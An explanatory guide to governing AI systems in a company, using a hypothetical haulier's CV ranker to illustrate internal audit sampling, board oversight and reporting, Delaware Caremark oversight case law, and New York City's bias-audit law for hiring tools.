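Suppose five hauliers each get a forecast of Polish demand with a 20% chance of being badly wrong. If the forecasts are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If all five use the same forecast from one model, the chance is 20%. They might then all open depots near the same city, push up rents and compete for too few customers. No company would discover this risk by checking its own forecasts, because their error rate is 20% in both cases, and nobody has the job of comparing the advice that all five receive.

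Calder can get some idea of what advice its competitors are getting by putting the question to several widely used models, without giving them any confidential information. If most recommend Poland, Calder should assume that its rivals have the same advice and work out whether its plan would still make money if three of them followed it.

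## Carrying out an internal audit of an AI system

The departments that use a system or oversee its risks are responsible for the hiring tests, human reviews and decision logs described so far. Internal auditors check whether those departments do this work, and whether they do it well enough. Suppose Calder's internal audit team, which has five people and no data specialist, examines the CV ranker. The audit has eight steps: scope, criteria, access, evidence, testing, findings, management's response and follow-up.

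### Setting the scope

The first step is to write a one- or two-page plan that lists the system, the period, the questions and anything the audit leaves out. Calder's plan covers all 11,500 graduate and driver applications the ranker has scored since January. Its questions are whether the scores reflect the CVs, whether anyone compares outcomes for men and women, and who can change the cut-off of 40.

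An audit plan that covered only the software would miss the administrator who sets the cut-off and the recruiters who read the ranking. Some forensic laboratories have made this mistake. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) examined five audits of STRmix, a program that estimates how strongly DNA evidence points to a suspect. An analyst has to tell the program how many people's DNA is in the sample. Two of the audits used the true number instead of an analyst's estimate, so they tested the program under easier conditions than those in real cases. In a third audit, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 samples that contained DNA from five people.

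### Where the criteria come from

Auditors compare what they find with statements called criteria. Some come from the law and Calder's own hiring policy, and auditors often take others from four professional documents.

| Document | What it covers | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| The IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards | How auditors plan, carry out and report their work | None for AI systems; an outside assessor reviews the audit team at least every five years |
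| The IIA's AI Auditing Framework | How an organisation governs, manages and audits AI | None |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | How an organisation identifies and reduces AI risks | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The policies and processes an organisation needs to manage AI | An outside body can certify the organisation |

The Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025, require auditors to check whether managers have set adequate criteria for the activity being audited and, if not, to agree some with managers or the board. The Standards don't define a good CV ranker. The AI Auditing Framework addresses AI more directly and aims for "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee. The IIA (2024) describes the framework's checklist as a quick-start guide that auditors should adapt. The institute has since added tools to help auditors apply the framework, according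 to IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026).

NIST, the US government's standards agency, published its voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. The framework's four functions are "govern", which covers policies and responsibilities; "map", which covers the system's purpose and the people it affects; "measure", which covers testing for risks; and "manage", which covers deciding what to do about them. Each organisation chooses which of the suggested outcomes to pursue, so a vendor's claim to follow the framework means little until an auditor knows which outcomes the vendor chose.

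ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires an organisation to assign roles, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct problems. A certification body inspects this management system and issues a certificate for a stated scope, usually valid for three years with annual checks. The certificate does not show that a particular ranker picks good drivers or treats women fairly, or that its vendor complies with the EU's AI Act. If the vendor offers Calder a certificate, the auditors should check that its scope includes the ranker and still ask for the test results.

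### Two frameworks for auditing algorithms

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, adapted audit methods from aviation, medical devices and finance for companies that build AI. They propose auditing a product before launch, when the company can still abandon it.

| Stage | What happens | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors review the intended use and whom it could harm | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
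| Mapping | They identify who built what and begin listing possible failures | Stakeholder map, interview notes |
| Artifact collection | They gather records of the data and the model | Audit checklist, descriptions of the model and data |
| Testing | They try the system where it is most likely to fail | Test results, chart of risks |
| Reflection | They compare the results with the company's principles | Plan for reducing risks, final report |

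One example is an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. While mapping the system, the auditors find that it may fail autistic people and people whose culture expects a serious face in photographs. Records of the training images show that about 78% of the people in them were 45 or younger, so the auditors know to test the booth on older faces.

Calder did not build its ranker, so its auditors can map how recruiters use it but depend on the vendor for records of the model. Raji and colleagues allow auditors to write missing documents themselves. Calder's auditors should instead report any missing documents, because an auditor who wrote the ranker's risk assessment would later have to judge their own work.

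In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) propose a "criterion audit", in which an independent outside auditor decides whether a system meets a published list of requirements. The company submits evidence, the auditor verifies it, and the public sees at least part of the result. In the version they recommend, the company runs its own tests and the auditor checks them, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. Auditors who ran the tests themselves might be less critical of them. However, Lam and colleagues acknowledge that checking someone else's evidence makes it easier to approve everything.

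Their criteria for hiring tools cover unequal outcomes, governance and risk assessment. The company must name a party accountable for bias, show that the party has done its job, and give it influence over changes to the product. Calder's original arrangement, in which the head of recruitment had the duty but not the power, would have failed these criteria.

Lam and colleagues also require each criterion to be clear enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion. In the DNA study, Jin and colleagues found that all five laboratory audits could count as compliant with a US standard while falling short of its aims, because its wording was vague. Laboratories had to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which they could do with little or no testing. The study doesn't show how often laboratories take advantage of such wording, because the researchers deliberately read the standard as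 permissively as possible, three of the audits predated it, and only one claimed to comply.

Calder's criterion could be "Every month since January, someone outside recruitment has compared men's and women's pass rates for each job and recorded what happened after any impact ratio below 0.80." If the record for May is missing, the auditors have an exception to report. "Recruitment considers the risk of bias" would be a worse criterion because one mention of bias at a meeting would satisfy it.

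### Getting access and collecting evidence

The access step produces a list of the records, people and systems the auditors need, with a date for each. Internal auditors' right to Calder's own records does not extend to the vendor. If the contract doesn't oblige the vendor to cooperate, the auditors may have to test the ranker from outside, by submitting invented CVs and comparing the scores. Their report should state which questions they could not answer without the vendor's cooperation.

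The auditors then build a file of evidence that would let another auditor reach the same conclusion. They should extract the scores themselves, because a spreadsheet from the recruiters might leave out the awkward cases. They should also check that the number of scores matches the number of applications. A log of settings will show who changed the cut-off and when. The hiring policy only describes what should happen, so the auditors need to watch recruiters at work as well. They should also interview others besides the head of recruitment, who sees only the shortlist and can tell them little about the rejections.

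*Human Capital Risk in an AI World* (Diamante, Chan and London, 2026), an article in the IIA's magazine, provides a more recent checklist that adds evidence from the people affected. Auditors using it confirm that the company tracks and resolves employees' challenges to AI decisions and uses them to improve the model. They also require managers to show that the figures collected on staff predict performance. Calder's auditors could ask for the same evidence about the ranker's scores.

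### What a clean sample proves

Auditors can run some checks on every application and others only on a sample. A computer can check all 11,500 applications to see whether the ranker rejected everyone who scored below 40 and nobody else. But someone has to read a CV to find out whether the parser left out a job, so the auditors do that check on a sample. They call each such omission an exception, and they must define what counts as one before they start reading, or they may be tempted to excuse the ones they find.

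Suppose they pick 60 applications at random and find no exceptions. If the true error rate were 5%, each file would have a 95% chance of being correct, and the chance that all 60 were correct would be:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

A rate above 5% would therefore produce a clean sample less than about one time in 20, so the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. They can't claim that it is below 1%, because at that rate they would find 60 clean files 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). That claim needs about 300 files without an exception:

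0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the number of files gives roughly the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate, which is 5% for 60 files (3/60) and 1% for 300 (3/300). At ten minutes a file, the larger sample takes 50 hours instead of ten. The larger sample matters because an error rate of 2% would affect 230 of the 11,500 applicants, yet a sample of 60 would contain no errors about 30% of the time.

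The calculation assumes a random sample. If the recruiters choose the files, they may pick ones they know are tidy, and 300 clean files would then say little about the rest. A sample can also be too small for the group that matters. A sample of 60 applications from the whole year would include only about eight from drivers, and eight clean files are consistent with an error rate of up to about 31%. Nobody has tested the ranker on drivers, so Calder's auditors take a separate random sample of 300 from the 1,500 driver applications. They find 12 exceptions, or 4%. The 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 7%, which means that roughly 30 to 100 drivers had a job missing from their score.

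### Writing the finding and getting a response

A finding explains what should have happened, what did happen, why, and with what effect.

| Part | Calder's finding |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The score takes account of every job on the CV |
| Condition | The parser left out a job in 12 of 300 driver applications |
| Cause | HR began using the ranker for drivers in January without testing it on their CVs |
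| Effect | Roughly 30 to 100 of the year's 1,500 driver applicants may have scored too low, and the ranker rejected some of them automatically |
| Recommendation | Turn off automatic rejection for drivers now; have the vendor fix the parser; reconsider the affected applicants |

The cause is the part auditors most easily get wrong. If Calder's auditors had written only "parser error", the vendor could fix the parser, and HR could start using the ranker for warehouse jobs next year without a test. Auditors may also soften a finding by assuming that someone will catch the problem. In one of the DNA audits, the software failed to link some people to samples that contained their DNA. The report claimed that a trained analyst would notice and correct this, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts did. Calder's auditors should not write that recruiters would spot a missing job unless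 they have seen recruiters do it.

Management's response records whether the head of recruitment accepts the finding, what will change, who will do it and by when. A response such as "We will raise this with the vendor" doesn't commit anyone to a result. Managers may decide to accept the risk. If the head of internal audit thinks the risk is too high for Calder to accept, the Standards require them to take the matter to senior management and, if that fails, to the board.

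At follow-up, the auditors need evidence that the fix worked, and an email from the vendor is not enough. Finding no exceptions in a new sample of 60 files is not enough either, because there would be a 9% chance of that result even if the error rate were still 4%. The auditors should first run the 12 CVs that produced errors through the new version, along with invented ones that list part-time jobs in different formats. They can then take another random sample of 300 to check whether the update caused new errors.

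### How many audit teams can do this

The surveys suggest that more teams include AI in their plans than feel able to audit it. *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their audit plans. Some of these assessments may only review the company's AI policy, so the share that have tested an AI system may be lower.

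In Optro's *Focus on the Future 2026*, a 2025 survey of 213 audit leaders in North America and Europe, fewer than 30% (28%, according to AuditBoard) felt confident about auditing AI risks. AuditBoard also reports that 63% of organisations had not defined a formal risk appetite or governance framework for AI, which leaves auditors with few internal criteria to use. AuditBoard sells software to auditors, so it benefits if they feel unprepared.

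The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), from the research arm of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), surveyed 373 heads of internal audit in late 2025. They expected to spend 9% of their audit plans on cybersecurity and 8% on other IT. The survey had no separate category for AI, so it does not show what share of those plans covered AI. Teams at organisations with up to 5,000 staff averaged 7.7 people, and 30% of all respondents called their funding insufficient, up from 22% a year earlier. In a related survey on fraud that uses AI, the IIA (2026) found that 55% of respondents lacked enough staff with the right skills to respond to it.

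In the Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2026/27*, 797 audit heads and senior auditors in Europe and the UK assessed 16 risks. Digital disruption, which includes AI, ranked second for importance but last for how well organisations manage it. It ranked eighth for the time auditors spend on it and 12th for how adequately they cover it, but first for increasing coverage. *The AI Act* (2025), a guide for internal auditors, reports a smaller survey of just over 40 companies, in which 48% of the audit teams had no IT specialist, yet 71% of respondents claimed a good or fair understanding of how to audit AI. All these surveys rely on auditors' opinions of their own work, and none tested whether auditors could find a fault in a system.

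### When auditors check their own work

A team with few specialists may still have advised on the system it later audits. In the *Pulse* survey, audit teams spent a quarter of their time on advice, and in the IIA's fraud survey 51% said they advised management on AI governance or policy. An auditor who advised HR to keep a log of changes to the cut-off can probably still judge the ranker fairly, but one who helped to choose 40 as the cut-off cannot. Before the team audits something it has advised on, the head of internal audit has to confirm that the advice does not compromise the team's objectivity. The Standards presume that auditors lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months.

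The Internal Audit Foundation found that 86% of heads of internal audit had at least one other responsibility, including compliance for 27%. The share who also ran their organisation's risk management programme had risen to 34% by 2025, according to the IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise*. If Calder's head of internal audit took over compliance, they would be responsible for the misconduct-alert system, and someone outside the audit team would have to oversee any audit of it.

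Diamante and colleagues suggest that internal auditors be accountable for monitoring how AI affects people and processes, because that responsibility is often divided among too many people. They also insist that managers must own the risk. Giving internal audit this role could fill a gap at Calder, but if the audit team ran the monthly comparison of pass rates, nobody independent inside the company could check it, so the HR analyst or the data team should run it.

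Auditors now use AI themselves. In the IIA's fraud survey, 19% used it extensively in fieldwork and another 39% used it occasionally. Gartner (2026), a research firm, polled 743 audit professionals and found that 30% used AI for audit testing. Suppose a Calder auditor saves 50 hours by having a chatbot compare the 300 driver CVs with the parser's output. If the chatbot misreads part-time jobs as the parser does, it will report no exceptions, and the auditors will wrongly conclude that the error rate is below 1%. They could guard against this by planting CVs with known omissions among the 300 and having a person reread a random sample of the files the chatbot passed.

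### Insiders or outsiders

Raji and colleagues defend internal audits by arguing that outsiders often see only a system's outputs, while its training data and earlier versions remain trade secrets. Outsiders also tend to arrive after launch, when the system may already have harmed people. Lam and colleagues reply that an employee's conflict of interest undermines any assurance given to the public or a regulator. They all have ties to BABL AI, a company that carries out external audits, but their objection is sound. A rejected applicant has little reason to trust a favourable report from Calder's own employees.

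Outside auditors usually depend on the company's money too. Lam and colleagues mention possible safeguards, such as banning audit firms from selling other services to the same client, making them legally liable for false assurance, or having the government choose the auditor. An organisation can also compromise an audit by letting the system's maker take part in it. Jin and colleagues found signs that STRmix's developers had done some or all of the work in several laboratories' audits, even though these were meant to show how well the laboratories' own staff used the software.

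Internal auditors have much less of an advantage over outsiders when the company bought the system. Calder's auditors can see every rejected application, but they have no more right to the vendor's code than an outside firm does. Outsiders can also get good access if the vendor agrees, as the researchers who audited pymetrics did.

The best choice of auditor depends on who needs to rely on the result. Calder's board mainly needs to know whether its managers control the ranker, and its own auditors can find that out if they hire a data specialist for the testing. If Calder wants applicants or a regulator to believe the result, it needs an outside auditor, who can save time by using the internal team's evidence file, provided they also draw a fresh sample.

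## What a board should ask for, decide and record

Calder's internal auditors can report that the CV ranker left jobs out of drivers' scores, but they can't make anyone stop using it. If the head of recruitment and the chief executive both refuse to stop, only the board can overrule them.

### Powers that managers lack

A board can set limits that apply to every department. HR keeps the savings from the ranker while the legal department deals with any lawsuits, so neither is well placed to decide how much risk Calder should take. The board could rule that no system may reject applicants for a type of job until someone outside recruitment has tested it on that type of job. It could also require managers to switch off any system that has gone 30 days without an owner. An auditor can tell whether managers have broken either rule, which would be impossible with a promise to "use AI responsibly".

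The board also decides which directors look at AI in detail. It can get evidence from internal audit or an outside firm without asking the managers concerned. If an executive ignores the limits it has set, the board can withhold their bonus or replace them.

A board can't hold anyone to account for AI if nobody is responsible for it. The pay consultancy Pearl Meyer surveyed 108 executives and directors, and 90% of the directors said that top executives and the people who report to them were responsible for leading on AI. The executives disagreed, Gerut (2026) reports in *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree*. In Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026), a survey of 200 executives involved in AI governance, just under half said their company had fully allocated responsibility for it. Only 41% had a complete inventory of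 AI models with an owner for each.

### Full board, audit committee or technology committee

Boards do most of their detailed work in committees of a few directors. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) reports that 17% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, now have a technology committee, up from 10% in 2018. Most of these companies have instead added AI to the work of an existing committee, usually the audit committee.

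| Who oversees AI | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | Can weigh the risks against the company's strategy | Has little time, and no director has to prepare in depth |
| Audit committee | Already questions evidence and hears from internal audit | Has a full agenda and may see AI only as a risk |
| Technology committee | Has more time and usually more expertise | Other directors may stop paying attention |

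Risk Management Magazine's *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (2026) warns that an audit committee may neglect the strategic side of AI. *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures* (Niemann, 2025) found that directors of the 100 largest US companies preferred the audit committee to oversee AI. But companies that chose another committee tended to describe its work more fully, and more of them wrote the duty into its charter. These companies may already have cared more about AI, and a fuller description does not prove closer supervision.

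Some boards divide AI oversight among committees. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* reports that Lockheed Martin's full board has the main responsibility, while three committees cover AI in finance, in classified programmes and in the training of developers. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) suggests a similar split, with the audit committee handling risk and the compensation committee handling the workforce and culture. Dividing the work this way can leave a system unmonitored. Calder's staff-scoring tool is a risk and also affects culture, so each committee could assume that the other was watching it.

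One committee should therefore see the whole inventory. At Calder this should be the audit committee, because the head of internal audit already reports to it. The full board should set the limits and supervise the strategy chatbot, which drafts papers for all the directors. Calder doesn't have enough systems to justify a technology committee.

### A one-page quarterly report

Suppose the search for unlisted tools has raised Calder's inventory from four systems to 12. The audit committee could receive this table every quarter.

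| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | Board's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | 9 | 12 | None |
| Systems without an owner | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Overdue tests | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Complaints upheld | 10 | 2 | None |
| Incidents | 3 | 1 | Tell the committee within five days |
| Systems stopped | 1 | 0 | None |

An incident here means an output that harmed someone or broke a rule. Below the table, the report should name the system without an owner and the two with overdue tests, and state what managers will do about them.

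PwC suggests other figures, including the share of high-risk systems that have passed testing and had an independent assessment, and the share of serious incidents that managers fixed on time. It also lists the percentage of employees who use approved AI tools every day, but notes that heavy use can be a sign of misuse.

Few directors think they get good information about AI. In a survey that PwC describes, 18% of directors rated the figures linking AI's results, risks and business performance as good or excellent. The share was 25% for information on AI investments and their returns, and 31% for information on the workforce's readiness.

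Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*, a survey of 772 directors and executives, found that 63% of organisations with high returns from AI discussed it at every board meeting, compared with 13% of those with low returns. Protiviti takes this as a sign that board attention improves returns, but boards may also discuss AI more when it is already going well. A quarterly report is frequent enough for Calder, provided that the board hears about serious incidents sooner.

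### How a reassuring report can hide a problem

Every measure of problems in Calder's table has improved since last quarter. A director who asked how managers produced these figures might learn the following.

Last quarter 40 people complained and Calder upheld 10 of the complaints. This quarter eight people complained and it upheld two. The share upheld was 25% both times, so the decisions are probably no better. Fewer people may have complained because HR had redesigned the rejection email and left out the sentence about appeals.

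Overdue tests fell from four to two because the data team changed two deadlines from quarterly to yearly, without running either test. The single incident is the only one anybody noticed. The zero for systems stopped could mean that none needed stopping or that no one had the authority to stop them. Coinbase Europe's board also received regular updates, which left out the broken monitoring rules.

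Percentages can mislead in the same way. If 11 of the 12 systems passed their last test, managers can report a 92% pass rate even if the one that failed is the CV ranker, which scores 11,500 people a year.

The committee can make such problems harder to hide by asking how many complaints were received and how many were upheld, and for a note of every change to a definition or deadline. Managers should be able to write "not known" without penalty, or they will be tempted to enter a zero. Internal audit could also pick one line each quarter, without warning, and recalculate it from the original records.

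### Decisions and minutes

The committee then has to decide something. Its decisions on this report might look like this.

| Problem | Decision | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system has no owner | Name an owner or switch it off | Chief executive | 14 days |
| The rejection email no longer mentions appeals | Restore the sentence and write to everyone rejected since the change | HR director | 7 days |
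| The data team postponed two tests | Run both tests and send the results to internal audit | Head of the data team | 30 days |

The minutes should record what the directors saw, what they asked and what they decided. "The committee noted the report" would not show whether anyone had read it. If the directors accept a risk, the minutes should give their reason and a date to review it. The next meeting can begin with any decisions that managers have not carried out.

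### The duty of oversight in Delaware

In Delaware, such records can determine whether directors have to face a lawsuit. The state's duty of oversight comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* explains that the Court of Chancery held in that case that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system of monitoring and reporting to the board. Shareholders can argue that the directors set up no such system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. In both cases, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

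*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the best-known case about a missing oversight system. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no rule requiring managers to report on the subject and no regular discussion of it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because safe food was essential to a company that made only ice cream.

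Shareholders made a similar argument about Boeing's board after two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. The court let the case continue, and it ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026).

In the *McDonald's* litigation, shareholders claimed that the global head of HR had ignored warnings of sexual harassment. The court ruled in January 2023 that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. That March it dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings. A ruling described in Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) held that directors and senior officers may be liable if they fail to respond in good faith to clear signs of sexual misconduct at work. The duty can therefore cover a company's culture as well as its products.

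### Why these claims usually fail

The judge in *Caremark* called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. The claim belongs to the company, so shareholders normally have to ask the board to sue. To avoid that step, they must show, with specific facts at the start of the case, that most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. Even gross negligence is not enough to make directors liable.

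The second *Boeing* case shows how hard this standard is to meet. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. The aviation regulator's later audit identified 97 alleged breaches of its rules. But Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the shareholders' case in August 2026, finding that the board had paid "substantial attention" to safety. Yim, Cohen and colleagues write in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that two committees oversaw safety and quality, and that the board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting.

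The shareholders had used those discussions as evidence, treating nearly every report of a manufacturing problem as a warning the board had ignored. Zurn agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* by Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose law firm represented Boeing. A warning counts only if the directors saw it, it clearly called for action and it concerned misconduct similar to what later caused the harm.

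This approach makes sense because directors who could be sued over every bad report would ask for fewer reports. But it also protects a board that receives reports on the same problem for years without much improvement. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), written after the ruling, advises boards to assign responsibility for critical risks, set up a process for escalating and fixing problems, and keep records made at the time. Calder should do all of this, but it would also need to check that the ranker's errors were falling.

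Some claims do survive. In a 2025 case about Regions Bank, the court inferred possible bad faith because the directors took a year and a half to end an illegal practice while they planned how to replace the revenue, according to Yim and colleagues. The same year, it let most of a case proceed against former directors and officers of Teligent, a drug company accused of having no proper system for overseeing compliance with drug regulations (Bonadurer, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*). Trials are very rare. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first such trial for a director of a public company, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled on the second day.

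As of May 2026, Bongiorno and colleagues knew of no decision on a claim about AI. The closest comparison is cybersecurity. In 2021 the court dismissed a claim over a data breach at the hotel company Marriott, and the judge stressed that any case of this type is hard to win (Troutman, 2021).

British law requires Calder's directors to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. If Calder were a Delaware company, its shareholders would struggle to argue that a hiring tool is as important to a haulier as food safety is to an ice cream maker. Shareholders in a recruitment agency would have a better case if the agency ranked all its candidates with AI and never told its board how the ranking performed. The case against Calder would also be stronger if its directors had learned that the ranker was breaking discrimination law and kept it for another year because a replacement was expensive.

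### How many boards say they oversee AI

Three counts of American companies give very different answers.

ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covers almost the whole US stock market. ISS-Corporate's *Artificial Intelligence and Governance* gives a figure for the S&P 500, and Wenger examined the S&P 100, which contains 100 of the largest companies in that index. Wenger works for Glass Lewis, which, like ISS, advises investors on how to vote at company meetings.

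| Source | Companies | Date of data | Disclosed board oversight of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 3,048 in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500 | January 2026 | 8% (245) |
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500 | 2025 | 22% |
| Wenger | S&P 100 | 2025 | 54% |

Company size could explain most of the difference, if disclosure is common among the very largest companies and rare among small ones. If all three sources had used the same definition at the same time, 54 companies in the S&P 100 would have disclosed oversight, along with about 56 of the other 400 in the S&P 500 (14%) and 135 of about 2,550 outside it (5%).

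But the sources used different methods. Wenger read the statements that companies send to shareholders before their annual meetings, and counted oversight by either the full board or a committee. ISS's researchers answer the question "Does the board have oversight over artificial intelligence?" (Ervine, *New AI & Vesting Factors in ISS Governance QualityScore*, 2025). They use only what companies disclose and make no estimates (ISS STOXX, *Governance QualityScore Methodology and Research Process*, 2026). The figures also change quickly. Only 3.2% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a matter for board oversight in 2023 (JD Supra, *ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season*).

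Disclosure is a poor measure of what boards do. More than 62% of the directors who responded to NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2025) said their full boards set aside time to discuss AI, so many boards probably discuss it without telling shareholders. That figure may be too high if directors interested in AI were more likely to respond. A company can also state that its audit committee oversees AI even if the committee spends only ten minutes a year on it.

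The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. Companies have a legal reason to disclose risks, since shareholders may sue over those they conceal. The increase therefore shows that lawyers and managers think AI could cause losses, but not that anyone is testing the systems.

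### What investors expect

In Glass Lewis surveys that Wenger describes, 65% of US investors wanted every company to disclose clearly how its board oversees AI, and 49% wanted that duty written into a committee charter or similar document. Companies are less keen on disclosure. In an ISS survey reported by Suljanovic (2026) in *Investors push boards toward stronger AI accountability*, 58% of investors thought companies that use AI heavily should already apply a global framework to assess its risks, while 84% of the other respondents thought it premature for most companies to disclose such frameworks. EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI* adds that investors want to know which managers brief the board on AI, and how often.

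Glass Lewis may advise investors to vote against directors if poor oversight of AI has caused material harm to shareholders, according to Weil's *Glass Lewis Policies Affecting Director Elections* (2026). This is a weak threat, since few directors leave after losing a vote. *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only four of the 63 nominees at US companies who failed to win a majority in 2026, for any reason, have left their boards. The policy also concerns harm to shareholders, and a ranker that unfairly rejected thousands of applicants might never affect the share price.

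### Whether boards need AI experts

Estimates of how many directors know about AI vary even more than the figures on oversight. The table compares four sources on the S&P 500.

| Source | Directors with AI expertise | Companies with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The Conference Board, 2025 | 2.7% | Not given |
| Henderson and Smith, 2026 | 5% | 37% |
| Suljanovic, on ISS-Corporate's data for 2025 | Not given | 31% |
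| Morgan Stanley, on ISS data for June 2026 | About 20% of non-executives | 68% |

Companies are unlikely to have appointed enough experts in a few months to raise the share from 31% to 68%. Morgan Stanley found that 62% of the non-executives with AI skills had joined their boards in 2022 or earlier. Most of the rise probably comes from new descriptions of existing directors, or from a broader definition of AI skills. One survey may count a director who has taken a course on AI, while another counts only those who have built AI systems.

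The case for experts is that directors can't challenge managers on a subject they don't understand. In a Conference Board survey of 130 executives, only 23% considered their board highly fluent in AI. An expert might notice that a vendor had tested a model on its own training data, which makes the model look better than it is. Other directors could easily miss that mistake.

The case against having an AI expert on the board is that the other directors may defer to the expert and stop checking for themselves. Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood discuss this danger in *Enhancing AI Governance*, a study of 1,120 large and medium-sized companies in developed countries. By mid-2025, 25% had an AI expert on the board, but only 14% had one who met all five of the study's criteria: expertise, independence, motivation, enough time, and a role with influence, such as a seat on a committee. The experts most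 often lacked an influential role.

The criteria are rough. A director counted as motivated if they owned at least $150,000 of the company's shares or were subject to a share-ownership policy, which is weak evidence of how hard they question managers. The study also did not test whether companies with well-placed experts had fewer problems with AI. Boeing's safety committee included independent directors with extensive engineering and aviation experience, which may have helped but did not end the manufacturing problems.

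Boards can also hire an outside adviser. In a foreword to the study, Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors suggests that an independent expert could report to the board regularly, or that all the directors could learn more about AI. An adviser is easier to replace than a director when the technology changes, but has no vote and may hesitate to upset a client. The board should choose the adviser itself, because one hired by the strategy director would have a reason to approve of the chatbot that director uses.

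A company that sells AI, or depends on it for most of its decisions, should have at least two directors who understand it well, so that one can challenge the other. Calder needs an adviser for the technical points and directors who can question evidence. Its directors can ask why complaints fell from 40 to eight, or how many planted errors the recruiters caught, without knowing how the ranker works.

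## Bias audits required by law: what happened in New York City

Calder's directors can choose whether to ask how the CV ranker treats women. In New York City, where Calder has a sales office, Local Law 144 requires some employers to pay an outside auditor to answer that question and to publish the results. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software.

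### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools" that employers use for hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that such a tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, reads that phrase narrowly. A tool meets the test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

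Every year, an employer that uses a tool covered by the law must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates in New York that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it, for instance to accommodate a disability.

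Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. If each tool counts as one violation, an employer could owe at most $547,500 a year per tool. The law does not specify whether each applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation. The duties fall on employers rather than vendors, mainly because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.40 can comply by publishing the figure and keep using the tool, although the employer may still be breaking other discrimination laws.

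Employers also judge for themselves whether the law covers them. Suppose Calder uses its ranker for sales jobs in New York and rejects everyone who scores below 40. The law applies because Calder relies on the score alone. If Calder then turns off automatic rejection and tells recruiters to give the score the same weight as experience, it can conclude that the law no longer applies. Recruiters may still follow the ranking from the same software, and applicants have no formal way to challenge Calder's conclusion.

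### Null compliance

The law's supporters expected applicants to use the published audits when deciding where to apply. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. If no audit can be found, the employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not cover it, or might be waiting for an auditor. It might also have an audit that is hard to find on its website or that it chose not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation, so they cannot count the employers that break the law. Some employers probably had nothing to audit, since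 Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some to avoid the tools.

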